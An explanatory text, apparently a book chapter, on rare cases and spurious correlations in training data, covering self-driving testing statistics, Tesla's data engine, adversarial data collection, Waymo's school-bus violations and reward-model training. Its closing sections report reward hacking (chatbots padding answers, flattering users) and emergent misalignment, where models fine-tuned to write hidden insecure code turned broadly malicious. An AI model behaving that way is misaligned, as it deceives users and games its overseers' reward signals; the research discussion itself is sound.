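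It is unclear whether neural networks follow the same pattern. A network can combine thousands of weak cues, so slight fog, slight glare and a slightly bent edge might each be harmless alone but together cause a wrong answer.

Covering arrays also depend on the tester having listed every factor that matters. Software testers can partly check their list by seeing whether the array leaves some branches of the program unused. If it does, NIST advises them to revise their factors and values. This check has no obvious equivalent for a trained network, which has weights instead of hand-written branches. All 26 photographs could share an unlisted cue, such as the traces left by one camera.

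Training also needs more examples than testing. One run of a program on a faulty combination usually reveals the fault, but a large network can memorise 26 images. A covering array is therefore more useful for planning a test set, or for choosing which scenes to photograph hundreds of times, than as a training set by itself.

### Rare scenes in a random sample

Most teams use the photographs their cameras happen to record, which mostly show ordinary scenes, instead of staging photographs for each combination of conditions. Conditions that are each fairly common can form a very rare combination. If night, fog, a steep angle, a bent sign, leaves in front of the sign and a wet lens each occur in one stop-sign image in ten, independently of one another, all six occur together in one image in a million.

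The chance that a random sample of a million images contains no such scene is:

$$(1 - 0.000001)^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx e^{-1} \approx 37\%$$

A sample of three million images has a 5% chance of missing a case that occurs once in a million images. A single example is not much to learn from, and collecting 100 would take about 100 million images on average. Even 100 might not be enough, since the 56 examples of waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds dataset were too few for standard training.

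A single one-in-a-million scene hardly affects a system's overall accuracy, but there may be many such scenes. If there were 1,000 of them, a million random images would include about 632 and miss the other 368. The chance that the next image showed one of the missing scenes would be about 368 in a million.

### Estimating what the sample missed

That calculation requires knowing how many rare scenes exist and how common each one is, which a real team doesn't know. The *Good-Turing estimate*, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, needs only the sample itself:

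$$P(\text{next image shows an unseen type}) \approx \frac{\text{number of types seen exactly once}}{\text{number of images}}$$

Suppose the team sorts 10,000 photographs by type of situation and finds 300 types that appear exactly once. An estimated 300/10,000, or 3%, of new photographs will then show a type of situation that the collection doesn't contain.

This works because a new photograph is in almost the same position as one picked at random from the 10,000 and set aside. The remaining 9,999 lack that photograph's type only if it was the sole example, which happens with probability 300/10,000. The estimate also agrees with the previous example, where a million images would include about 368 of the 1,000 rare scenes exactly once, which again gives 0.037%.

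The estimate depends on how finely the team sorts its photographs. If the team counted every photograph as a separate type, the estimate would be 100%. The estimate also applies only to new photographs from the same source, so the team can't use 10,000 American images to estimate how much is missing for Japan. It measures how often unseen situations will turn up, but not how many there are. The 3% could consist of 300 situations that each occur once in 10,000 photographs, or 30,000 that each occur once in a million.

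### How much a clean test record proves

A team can also skip the sorting and just test the system on random examples from the conditions in which it will work. If it makes no mistakes in *n* trials, the *rule of three* gives an upper limit of about 3/*n* for its true failure rate, with 95% confidence. The limit is the failure rate *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

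A detector that correctly classifies all 10,000 stop signs in a random sample could still miss three in every 10,000 on the road. At that rate, a car that passes 20 stop signs a day would miss about two a year, and a fleet of 1,000 such cars would miss about six a day.

Kalra and Paddock used the same reasoning in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, to calculate how far self-driving cars would have to drive to prove that they were safe. In the United States in 2013, there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles of driving. Dividing three by that rate gives 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

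That is the most favourable case, since it assumes no deaths. The table gives the miles needed for this goal and two harder ones, all at 95% confidence. The last row also allows a 20% chance that the test misses a real improvement.

| Goal | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no higher than this, if none occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
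| Measure a rate of this size to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show that the rate is 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by then, less than any figure in the table, and had been in 11 crashes. Showing a 5% improvement in the death rate, instead of 20%, would take 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths before the cars went on sale, and recommended adding methods such as simulation and pilot studies.

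The waiting times depend on the size of the fleet. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, calculates that 10,000 cars could drive the 275 million miles in six weeks. The 11 billion miles would take about five years. By then the developer would presumably have changed the software many times, and the early miles would be evidence about a system no longer in use. The human death rate used for comparison also changes over time. In the United States, it was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994.

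### Koopman's heavy tail

The RAND calculation treats all failures alike, so it doesn't show whether fixing the failures testers find will make a car much safer. That depends on how many different causes the failures have. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) compares two hypothetical cars. Each meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles at first, then drives a billion miles while its engineers fix every problem they see.

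| | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
| How often each kind occurs | Every 100 million miles | Every 100 billion miles |
| Kinds met in a billion miles | All 100, about ten times each | About 1,000, nearly all once |
| Miles between surprises after the fixes | With luck, no surprises left | 1.01 million |

In the second case, the engineers fix 1,000 problems and the car is only 1% safer. Another billion miles would improve safety by about the same amount, and the car would need to drive about 69 billion miles to meet half of the kinds of problem. This distribution has a *heavy tail*, meaning that it contains many events that are each very rare but together too common to ignore. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), a post in which Koopman announced a paper on the idea, argues that a heavy tail could make it impossible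 to get cars acceptably safe by driving them and fixing each failure. Koopman thinks cars also need a way to recognise that they have met something new.

These numbers are hypothetical, and Koopman puts a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on the slide. The Good-Turing estimate suggests a way to tell which case applies. With 100 kinds of surprise, almost every kind would have occurred several times by the end of the billion miles, whereas with 100,000 kinds, only about five would have occurred twice. A developer whose log contains almost only new surprises is therefore probably dealing with a heavy tail.

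In the more recent essay with the two poles, Koopman is more confident that the tail is heavy. He argues that ordinary things combine in far too many ways to catch every combination. He thinks it will easily take a decade to catch enough of them to make the remaining risk acceptable, if it can be done at all. He defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, and says that any mistake not caused by faulty equipment is an edge case by definition. This definition is too broad, because a network that has learned a shortcut can also fail on a common situation. It also makes it impossible to test whether edge cases cause the failures.

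One of his own examples suggests the tail may be easier to shorten than the arithmetic implies. His team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor roadworks. The same additional training data might fix the system's trouble with both a child in a yellow raincoat and a worker in a yellow vest, which would look like two separate surprises in a log.

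### Does a network need to see every case?

Koopman's arithmetic assumes that fixing one surprise doesn't help with the others. But someone who knows what stop signs and fog look like can recognise a stop sign in fog the first time they see one. A network that had learned the right rule could handle most of the 16.8 million scenes after training on a small fraction of them. Researchers call this ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts *compositional generalisation*.

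Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, worked out how few examples could be enough in the ideal case. A network turns each image into a list of numbers. Suppose that this list is always the sum of one part for colour and another for shape. Then:

$$\text{blue circle} = \text{blue square} + \text{red circle} - \text{red square}$$

The three combinations on the right determine the one on the left, so the network doesn't need to see a blue circle. Uselis and colleagues proved that, if the parts are also independent enough, two combinations per value are enough for a linear classifier to classify all the others correctly. With ten colours and ten shapes, it could learn from 20 combinations and correctly classify the other 80. By the same logic, 37 well-chosen scenes would determine the lists for the entire stop-sign grid.

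In their experiments, networks came close to this ideal only when trained on most of the combinations. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 on images with two labelled properties, such as a digit and its colour, and tested it on pairs of values that never appeared together in training. When each property had three values and the training set paired each value with two of its three possible partners, the network was almost perfect on combinations from the training set. On new combinations, its accuracy at recognising digits dropped by about 78%, while its accuracy at recognising a shape's orientation fell by only 3%.

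They then increased the share of combinations in the training data:

| Share of combinations seen | What the network learned | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | Mostly spurious features | About chance |
| 25–75% | Features that identify each property but don't simply add up | 60–80% |
| Over 75% | Nearly additive features | Above 90% on most datasets |

In the middle range, the network's features already contained the information needed for the task. When Uselis and colleagues retrained a linear classifier on those features with examples of every combination, accuracy reached 100%. But developers would like to avoid collecting every combination. The accuracies on unseen combinations are also somewhat optimistic, because the researchers used the test data to choose the best version of each network.

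Adding more images of the same combinations helped little. With four times as many, accuracy on unseen combinations was still 60–80% lower than on familiar ones. Each value appeared in only one combination in that test, so every digit had its own colour and, as in the clean stop-sign collection, more images of the same kind could not separate digit from colour. The experiment with more combinations is better evidence that variety matters.

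Pretraining on large collections helps a network recognise new combinations. Uselis and colleagues tested several pretrained models, including CLIP, which learned from images with captions, and DINOv2, which learned from images alone. They estimated the part for each value from two combinations, as in the proof. On every dataset, the best model then recognised at least one of the properties more than 90% of the time in new combinations. CLIP was best at colours, and DINOv2 at properties such as shape and orientation. No model was perfect, and all improved when the researchers trained a classifier on more combinations. CLIP dates from 2021 and DINOv2 from 2023, so newer models may do better.

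The study varied only two properties at a time, and the researchers expect the problem to be harder with more. If a network also needed 75% of the combinations in the stop-sign grid, it would need 12.6 million scenes, but the study doesn't show that the same share would apply.

Recognising each part of a new scene may also not be enough. In these experiments, the right answer for colour never depended on shape, but in Koopman's example, the right response to a stop sign depends on whether the person is holding the pole up or just leaning on it. A linear classifier that works with a sum of parts can't represent some rules of this kind, such as the XOR rule from the section on balancing. A car therefore needs training examples that show how the parts interact, or some other source of that knowledge.

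### Common and rare concepts

A network handles new combinations more easily if it has learned the parts well, which depends partly on how often the parts appear in its training data. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024), Udandarao and colleagues compared how often a concept occurred in a model's pretraining data with how well the model recognised it without further training ("zero-shot"). They found a log-linear trend, in which each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the number of examples by the same factor.

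If going from 100 images of a concept to 1,000 raised accuracy by ten points, gaining another ten would take an increase from 1,000 to 10,000. If the concept appears in one web image in a million, a random collection would need about 100 million images to include 100 examples and ten billion to include 10,000. Average accuracy was significantly lower for concepts that never appeared in the pretraining data than for those that did.

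The trend comes from comparing different concepts in models from 2024 or earlier, and common concepts may also be easier to recognise for other reasons. Still, it supports a narrower version of the reply to Koopman. A network might recognise a familiar stop sign in an unfamiliar setting, but a type of sign that rarely appears in its data is harder, and collecting a larger random sample is an inefficient way to fix that.

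## Collecting the cases a trained system gets wrong

Instead of collecting ever larger random samples, a team can use its current network to decide what to collect next. The network's mistakes show which situations the training set covers badly, and the team looks for more examples of those. The cycle has five steps:

1. Train a network on the existing data.
2. Run it on new inputs, either in normal use or in tests designed to make it fail.
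3. Find the inputs it gets wrong.
4. Collect and label more inputs like those.
5. Add them to the training set and start again.

The third step is usually the hardest, because someone or something has to notice the mistake.

### Stop signs from Tesla's cars

The best-known version is Tesla's "data engine", which Andrej Karpathy, then the company's head of AI, presented in several talks between 2019 and 2021. According to CleanTechnica's *Tesla's Andrej Karpathy Talks Neural Networks & Tesla Autopilot* (2019), Tesla deployed a network, added its errors to the training set, and repeated this until the network was accurate enough.

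Karpathy often used stop signs as his example. He showed signs half hidden by branches, signs held by people, and signs with a plate underneath that exempted right turns. Roboflow (2020), summarising one of the talks, also mentions signs that apply only under certain conditions. American school buses carry such a sign on a folding arm, and it applies only while the arm is out.

These signs need different kinds of data. More photographs of half-hidden signs can help a network detect them. But the network can't learn when a driver turning right may ignore a stop sign from photographs labelled only "stop sign", so the team also has to label which movements each sign applies to.

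Hearts and Minds Investments describes how Tesla sent a small detector to more than 800,000 cars to find hidden signs. The detector selected images that probably showed such a sign, and the cars sent them back. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Fast Tracking Full Self-Driving Development With Advanced Neural Net Training Techniques* (2020) reports a sample of about 10,000 images, which Tesla examined and used for training.

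Even a poor detector can save a lot of work. Suppose that one image in 100,000 shows a half-hidden stop sign, and that the detector finds half of these but also wrongly selects one in 10,000 of the other images. From 100 million images, it returns about 500 real examples and 10,000 false alarms. Staff then check about 10,500 images to find 500 examples, instead of about 50 million random ones. False alarms still make up about 95% of the images they check, and Towards AI notes that Karpathy discussed ways to keep them from overwhelming the people who label the images.

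The detector also misses 500 real examples, probably the signs that look least like the ones the team already had. Each round therefore mainly adds cases similar to those already collected.

Karpathy told a computer vision conference in 2021 that Tesla was using 221 triggers to select recordings. One trigger responded when the radar and the cameras disagreed, another when a detected object flickered in and out of view, and another when the driver braked hard. Tesla also ran new networks in "shadow mode", in which a network makes predictions in customers' cars without controlling the cars. The newsletter Dynamically Typed reports that a network too large to run in a car first labeled the recordings, and people then corrected the labels.

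Karpathy's talks explain the method well but don't compare it with training on the same number of random images. They show that a large fleet can find rare scenes, but not how much those scenes improved the cars' driving.

### Failures that nothing flags

Every trigger depends on some sign that something is wrong. If a network misses a stop sign in every frame, its detections don't flicker. If the driver also misses the sign, there is no braking to reveal the error. A driverless car has no driver whose actions can be compared with the network's output.

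A shortcut that keeps working is just as hard to notice. The network that recognised hospitals by a metal token gave mostly correct answers in those hospitals, so few of its errors there would have revealed that it relied on the token, and the developers needed scans from other hospitals to find more.

A team can also check a random sample of unflagged inputs. This can reveal a common failure, but finding a rare one takes a much larger sample, as the previous section shows.

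### People who write examples to fool a model

Developers can also look for failures before they release a system. In *adversarial data collection*, people try to write new examples that the current model gets wrong. This differs from adversarial filtering, described in the section on balancing, which only selects from existing examples or machine-written endings.

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) used this method to build *Adversarial NLI*, a dataset for the same task as SNLI. A worker received a premise and a target label and wrote a hypothesis to match. The model answered immediately. If the model was right, the worker tried again, and if it was wrong, other people checked the label. After each round, the researchers trained a new model on the enlarged data and had workers try to make it fail.

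| Round | Model under attack | Training examples collected | Apparent error rate | Error rate after checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 16,946 | 29.7% | 18.3% |
| 2 | RoBERTa, also trained on round 1 | 45,460 | 16.6% | 8.1% |
| 3 | RoBERTa, also trained on rounds 1 and 2 | 100,459 | 17.5% | 8.6% |

The models became harder to fool after the first round, but RoBERTa was stronger than BERT from the start, so the new data may explain only part of the improvement. The premises in the third round came from more varied sources, which may explain why the error rate did not fall again.

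The check showed that about half of the apparent errors in the last two rounds were not real errors. This problem affects every method that collects disagreements between a model and its labels. Suppose 2% of the labels in a two-class dataset are wrong and a model is right 95% of the time, independently of the labels. Then 28% of the disagreements are labelling errors. If the model's accuracy improves to 99%, the share rises to 67%. A team therefore has to check apparent errors more carefully as the model improves, before training on them.

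BERT's results show how much the new examples helped against later attacks. Accuracies are in percent, and guessing would score about 33%. BERT's score in the first row is zero by design, because the first test set contains only examples that had fooled it.

| BERT's training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI and MultiNLI | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 |
| With round 1 added | 44.2 | 32.6 | 29.3 |
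| With rounds 1 and 2 added | 57.3 | 45.2 | 33.4 |
| With all three added | 57.2 | 49.0 | 46.1 |

The first two rounds helped much less on the tests from later rounds. Adding the first round raised accuracy by 44 points on its own test, but by less than four on the second test and less than one on the third. Adding the second round raised accuracy by about 13 points on each of the first two tests, but by only about four on the third.

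*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned the procedure into a public website, where anyone could try to fool a model and other people checked the results. It began with natural language inference, question answering, sentiment and hate speech. The reported error rates after checking were about a third for the first three tasks and 44% for hate speech. These rates depend on the writers' skill as well as the model, so they don't estimate how often the models fail in ordinary use.

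### Does this data help on other tests?

Hard examples do not necessarily make a good training set. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) tested this in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. They randomly assigned workers to write questions either that fooled a model or without a model. Random assignment matters because earlier adversarial datasets also differed from ordinary ones in their writers and source texts.

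Compared with models trained on the ordinary questions, models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial datasets, but they did worse on a varied set of tests from other sources. Counterfactual edits also helped most on test examples made the same way.

One plausible reason is that the current model's weaknesses determine what goes into the dataset. If a stop-sign detector fails mainly on hand-held signs at dusk, the new images will mostly show those. They fill a gap, but they provide little information about Japanese signs or snow, and they misrepresent how common each situation is.

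*Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2022) reports better results from a longer experiment, which ran 20 rounds of collection for natural language inference using a small set of premises. Models trained on the adversarial examples made 26% fewer errors on an expert-written test set than models trained on ordinary examples. The adversarial examples were also more varied and contained fewer annotation artefacts. The two studies don't really contradict each other, since one tested transfer to other sources and the other tested thorough coverage of a narrow area. A team could reasonably use adversarial examples to fill gaps, as long as it also keeps collecting ordinary data and tests on both.

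### Simulated scenes

Developers of self-driving cars simulate scenes they can't ask workers to stage, such as a tornado or a child running into traffic. In older simulators, designers build the objects by hand or alter recordings of real drives. Newer simulators use *world models*, networks that learn from video to generate a scene and continue it as the car moves.

In *The Waymo World Model* (2026), the robotaxi company Waymo describes a world model for driving, based on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind. It produces camera images and matching lidar data (distances measured by laser). Engineers can control the scene with text, a road layout or a chosen driving path. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded street. They show the range of scenes the model can produce, but not how much training or testing on those scenes improves the cars.

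NVIDIA's *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (2025) comes closer to measuring a benefit. It generated driving videos from road layouts and object positions, so the correct labels were known in advance. Adding the videos to real training data improved the detection of other road users and lanes.

Simulation works best for failures that a team already knows about. Once a car has made a mistake, engineers can recreate the scene, vary the light or the distance, and run it again on every new version of the software. Finding an unknown failure is harder, because a simulator contains only what its makers or its training data supply. In a hand-built simulator, a school bus has a stop arm only if someone adds one. A world model, even if its training videos include stop arms, may show them folding away too soon or leave out the driver's signals to waiting children.

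Generated scenes can also introduce new shortcuts. If every elephant in the training set comes from a simulator, a model can learn to recognize elephants by the traces the simulator leaves. The team can reduce this problem by generating ordinary scenes as well, as SPIRE did by adding grey boxes to images both with and without rackets. But the team still has to check the result on real recordings.

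### Waymo and the stopped school buses

A system can fail in many ways in one familiar situation, as a recent case involving school buses shows. American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and wait until the lights are off and the arm is back in. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station showed a driverless Waymo car going around such a bus, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, opened an investigation in October.

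The report prompted the school district in Austin, Texas, to review footage from its bus cameras, which record passing cars. The district found 20 violations by Waymo cars since August, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. None of its bus drivers had reported them. Waymo's own monitoring had found one case on 22 September, but much of the public evidence came from cameras unconnected to the company.

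Waymo explained the cause in its recall report, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025). The cars were designed not to block buses and other priority vehicles. A software release of 20 August changed how they predicted other road users' intentions. After that, cars waiting for a school bus sometimes drove on because the software classified them as blocking it. The cars had correctly stopped for the bus, so more photographs of school buses might not have solved the problem.

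Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritized moving out of the way over waiting for the bus, and it made other changes to how the cars behave around school buses. Waymo linked the fault to 12 citations from 25 September to 14 November and reported no collisions.

This fault can't explain everything. Atlanta's schools counted nine violations since May 2025, as Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, and May was three months before the faulty release. Violations also continued after the update:

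- The Austin district counted five more between Waymo's letter of 5 November and its own memo of 20 November. Some of these may have involved cars that did not yet have the new software.
- By 1 December Waymo had received its 20th citation in Austin, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025).
- In early December the district provided seven buses for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars. Two or three violations followed, a district official says in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.
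- On 19 December a car seems to have slowed down without stopping while an adult and a child crossed in front of it. The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* (2026) describes the video.

The best-documented violation took place on 12 January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes it in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. This was a different fault from the one the recall had dealt with.

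The district's count rose from 19 in late November to 24 by mid-January. The first 19 came in roughly three months and the next five in about eight weeks, including the winter holiday, so the problem continued, though perhaps at a lower rate.

In November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the update had been adequate, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The agency said that most of the incidents it knew of had occurred after the update, but that period was also much longer than the one before it. If incidents had continued at a constant rate from 22 September 2025 until the inquiry opened, about 86% of them would have come after 17 November 2025. The total number is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), so outsiders can't calculate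 whether the rate fell.

Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a violation can lead to a citation only if someone records it. The company also says its cars do better than human drivers around school buses. People do often pass buses illegally. Austin's buses record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, and five other vehicles passed the bus on 12 January. But a fair comparison needs both the number of violations and the number of times each kind of driver met a stopped bus.

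### Abstaining, slowing down and handing over

Since some cases will always be missing from the data, a system also needs a safe response to inputs it can't handle. The simplest response for a classifier is to *abstain*, or give no answer, when its highest probability is below a chosen threshold, but this reduces its coverage, the share of inputs it answers. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020), Kamath, Jia and Liang tested a model on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar kinds of question. To keep its accuracy at 80%, it could answer 48% of them. A second model, trained to predict when the first would be wrong, raised this to 56%.

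Letting a model abstain when its confidence is low works poorly against shortcuts, because a network can be very confident when it uses one. A detector that relies on red octagons may be 99% confident that the octagon on a T-shirt is a stop sign. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found on five datasets that abstaining raised average accuracy but often widened the gap between groups. In some groups, accuracy fell as the model abstained more. Abstaining helped every group when the researchers first trained the model to perform about equally well on all of them, so it is more useful after balancing than as a substitute for it.

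A moving car can't give no answer, and slowing down may not be enough. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that an unoccupied Waymo car encountered a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit on 20 April 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says that on faster roads, the cars may slow but not stop after detecting water that may be too deep to cross. In this case the system could detect the danger, but its response was too weak.

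Stopping can also cause problems. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo cars froze and blocked other traffic in San Francisco in December 2025 because a power failure had knocked out the traffic lights. Waymo later explained that its cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm. The power failure led to so many requests at once that answers were delayed. Asking people for help works only if enough of them are available, and the wrong answer in Austin shows that they can also make the car's decision worse.

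The remaining option is to keep the system out of situations it is known to handle badly. After the flood, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent fix, according to NHTSA (2026). It also restricted freeway driving after finding that its cars might enter closed construction zones at speed, according to a separate NHTSA recall notice. The Austin district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school, but the district says the company refused.

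## Fine-tuning data for language models and reward models

A chatbot can encounter at least as many unexpected situations as a driverless car, and its developers shape its answers with comparatively small datasets. They start with a *pretrained* language model, which has learned from a huge amount of text, and *fine-tune* it by training it further on selected examples. Many also train a *reward model*, a network that scores answers, on people's choices between pairs of answers. Both kinds of data can contain spurious correlations, and in fine-tuning data the misleading feature may appear in every example.

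### Why reward models like long answers

To train a reward model, developers show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. The model gives each answer *y* to a prompt *x* a score *r*, and training adjusts the scores to predict people's choices:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

An answer that scores two points higher than another therefore has an 88% chance of being preferred. Developers then train the chatbot to write high-scoring answers, or have it write several and keep the highest-scoring one.

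Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, examined 700,000 pairs of answers and found that people had chosen the longer one about 60% of the time. A reward model can therefore predict people's choices better than chance by favouring the longer answer. Bold type, stock openings and flattery can become cues in the same way. Length is partly a legitimate cue, since a longer answer may be more complete. But a chatbot trained to score well on the reward model can learn to pad every answer, which is a form of *reward hacking*.

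### Shuffling answers between prompts

The method that Liu and colleagues propose, robust reward-model training (RRM), needs no list of misleading features. It takes the two answers to a prompt and adds four answers to two other, randomly chosen prompts. These six answers form 15 pairs, all shown with the original prompt:

| Pair | Number of pairs | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers belong to the prompt | 1 | The answer people chose wins |
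| One belongs, the other doesn't | 8 | The answer that belongs wins |
| Neither belongs | 6 | Tie |

In the eight mixed pairs, the winner and the loser are each as likely to be an answer people had chosen as one they had rejected, so long answers win as often as they lose on average. Adding all eight to the original pair would lower the longer answer's win rate from 60% to about 51%.

Most of the new pairs are too easy to improve the model much, because the wrong answer is about a different topic. Liu and colleagues therefore ran an ordinary reward model on a random half of them and kept only those where its prediction was off by at least 20 percentage points. The final set had 2.4 million pairs.

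Average accuracy rose from 80.6% to 84.2% on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models prefer the better of two answers. Most of the gain came from difficult chat questions, where accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6%. Accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%.

The researchers also used the reward models to train chatbots. The table includes ODIN, an earlier method that separates only length from quality. MT-Bench scores go up to 10, and win rates are percentages against GPT-4 on the AlpacaEval-2 test.

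| Reward model | MT-Bench | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.27 | 41.1 | 33.5 | 2,416 |
| ODIN | 8.39 | 37.1 | 48.3 | 1,559 |
| RRM | 8.31 | 43.3 | 52.5 | 1,723 |
| RRM without ties | 8.44 | 43.2 | 51.7 | 1,722 |

ODIN achieved almost four-fifths of RRM's improvement in the adjusted win rate and did slightly better on MT-Bench, so length was probably the most important cue in this data. The tied pairs made little difference.

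To test the method on a cue it was not given, Liu and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to one in ten of the chosen answers in the training data. They trained both kinds of reward model on this data and used each to pick the best of 8 or 64 new answers, some of which began with the same phrase. RRM was less likely than the ordinary model to favour answers with the phrase.

This phrase was an easy case because it is unrelated to the prompt. Shuffling can balance generic flattery, such as praise for a good question, for the same reason, but it can't balance flattery that consists of agreeing with a user's mistaken opinion. An answer that does this is specific to its prompt, so it is always the preferred answer in the mixed pairs, and none of the added pairs ranks it below a frank answer to the same question.

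### Changing the quality instead of the style

Another approach is to write new answers that differ in quality. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, call their version Crome. It has four steps:

1. A language model lists the qualities that matter for an answer, such as factual accuracy and relevance.
2. It rewrites existing answers to make one of these qualities better or worse while changing as little else as possible. Each rewrite forms a pair with its original, and the better version wins.
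3. The program shows pairs of answers with an unrelated question and labels them as ties.
4. It keeps the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about, and trains on them together with the original data.

The third step is necessary because quality and style change together. A rewrite that makes an answer clearer may also make it longer, and the reward model could learn to reward the length. When the same two answers appear under an unrelated question, neither is any use, so the extra length should earn nothing. For a tied pair with a score difference of Δ, training minimises:

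$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\ln \sigma(\Delta) + \ln \sigma(-\Delta)\right], \qquad \sigma(\Delta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}$$

This is smallest when the two scores are equal.

The table gives the percent accuracy on RewardBench of three reward models based on Gemma-2-9B, a language model from Google. All three used the same original preference dataset, which was smaller than the RRM study's.

| | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
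|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.9 | 97.1 | 97.5 |
| Difficult chat | 63.6 | 71.1 | 72.3 |
| Safety | 77.5 | 74.7 | 87.1 |
| Reasoning | 85.9 | 87.3 | 94.4 |
| Average | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 |

Part of this gain depends on the model that writes the edits. Crome's average lead over RRM was 5.3 points when Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the edits and 2.6 points when the weaker Gemma-3-27B did. Srivastava and colleagues take the remaining lead as evidence that the method does more than transfer knowledge from the editing model. With a reward model based on Qwen2.5-7B, the lead was only 1.1 points, and Crome did worse than RRM on difficult chat.

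Srivastava and colleagues also tried pairs that differ only in style. The language model rewrote the worse answer to match the better one's content while keeping the worse answer's style, and the pair counted as a tie. This version did best on reWordBench, which changes the wording or format of the test examples without changing which answer is better. The version with unrelated questions did best on RewardBench. Every version with ties beat the version without them. Rewriting an answer's style without changing its content is hard, which may be why neither kind of tie did best on both tests.

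The changes in reWordBench include paraphrases, odd punctuation and irrelevant code, none of which were in Crome's training data. Crome was more accurate than RRM on 21 of the 23 kinds of change. But its accuracy was 19.8% lower than on RewardBench, compared with a drop of 21.5% for RRM, so unlisted style cues remained a large problem for both. Crome also replaces a list of misleading features with a list of good ones. The original pairs still reward a good quality that is missing from the list, but it could lose influence, as intended features do when editors of counterfactual data never change them.

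### When every example has the same persona

In a more extreme case in 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, a result the researchers called *emergent misalignment*.

*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to a correlation that the data's creators introduced. They had asked a language model to write code with hidden flaws, as if it were a malicious programmer. Because every example combined a task (writing insecure code) with a persona (someone who deceives the user), the fine-tuned model learned both.

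A language model's answer can be seen as a mixture over the personas it might adopt:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{\text{persona}} P(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt, persona})\; P(\text{persona} \mid \text{prompt})$$

Before fine-tuning, a model is likely to answer a question about network security in the voice of a security engineer and a child's question in the voice of a teacher. According to Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, fine-tuning makes a malicious persona more likely for every prompt, including those unrelated to code.

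Their main evidence is that, in the original study, the fine-tuned model did not become broadly misaligned when the user in the training examples asked for the same insecure code for teaching purposes. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, repeated this comparison with GPT-4.1 and found almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When they rephrased the questions to sound like preparation for a class, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. The teaching request had apparently confined the bad behaviour to prompts that resembled the training data, which makes the original comparison weaker evidence than it seemed.

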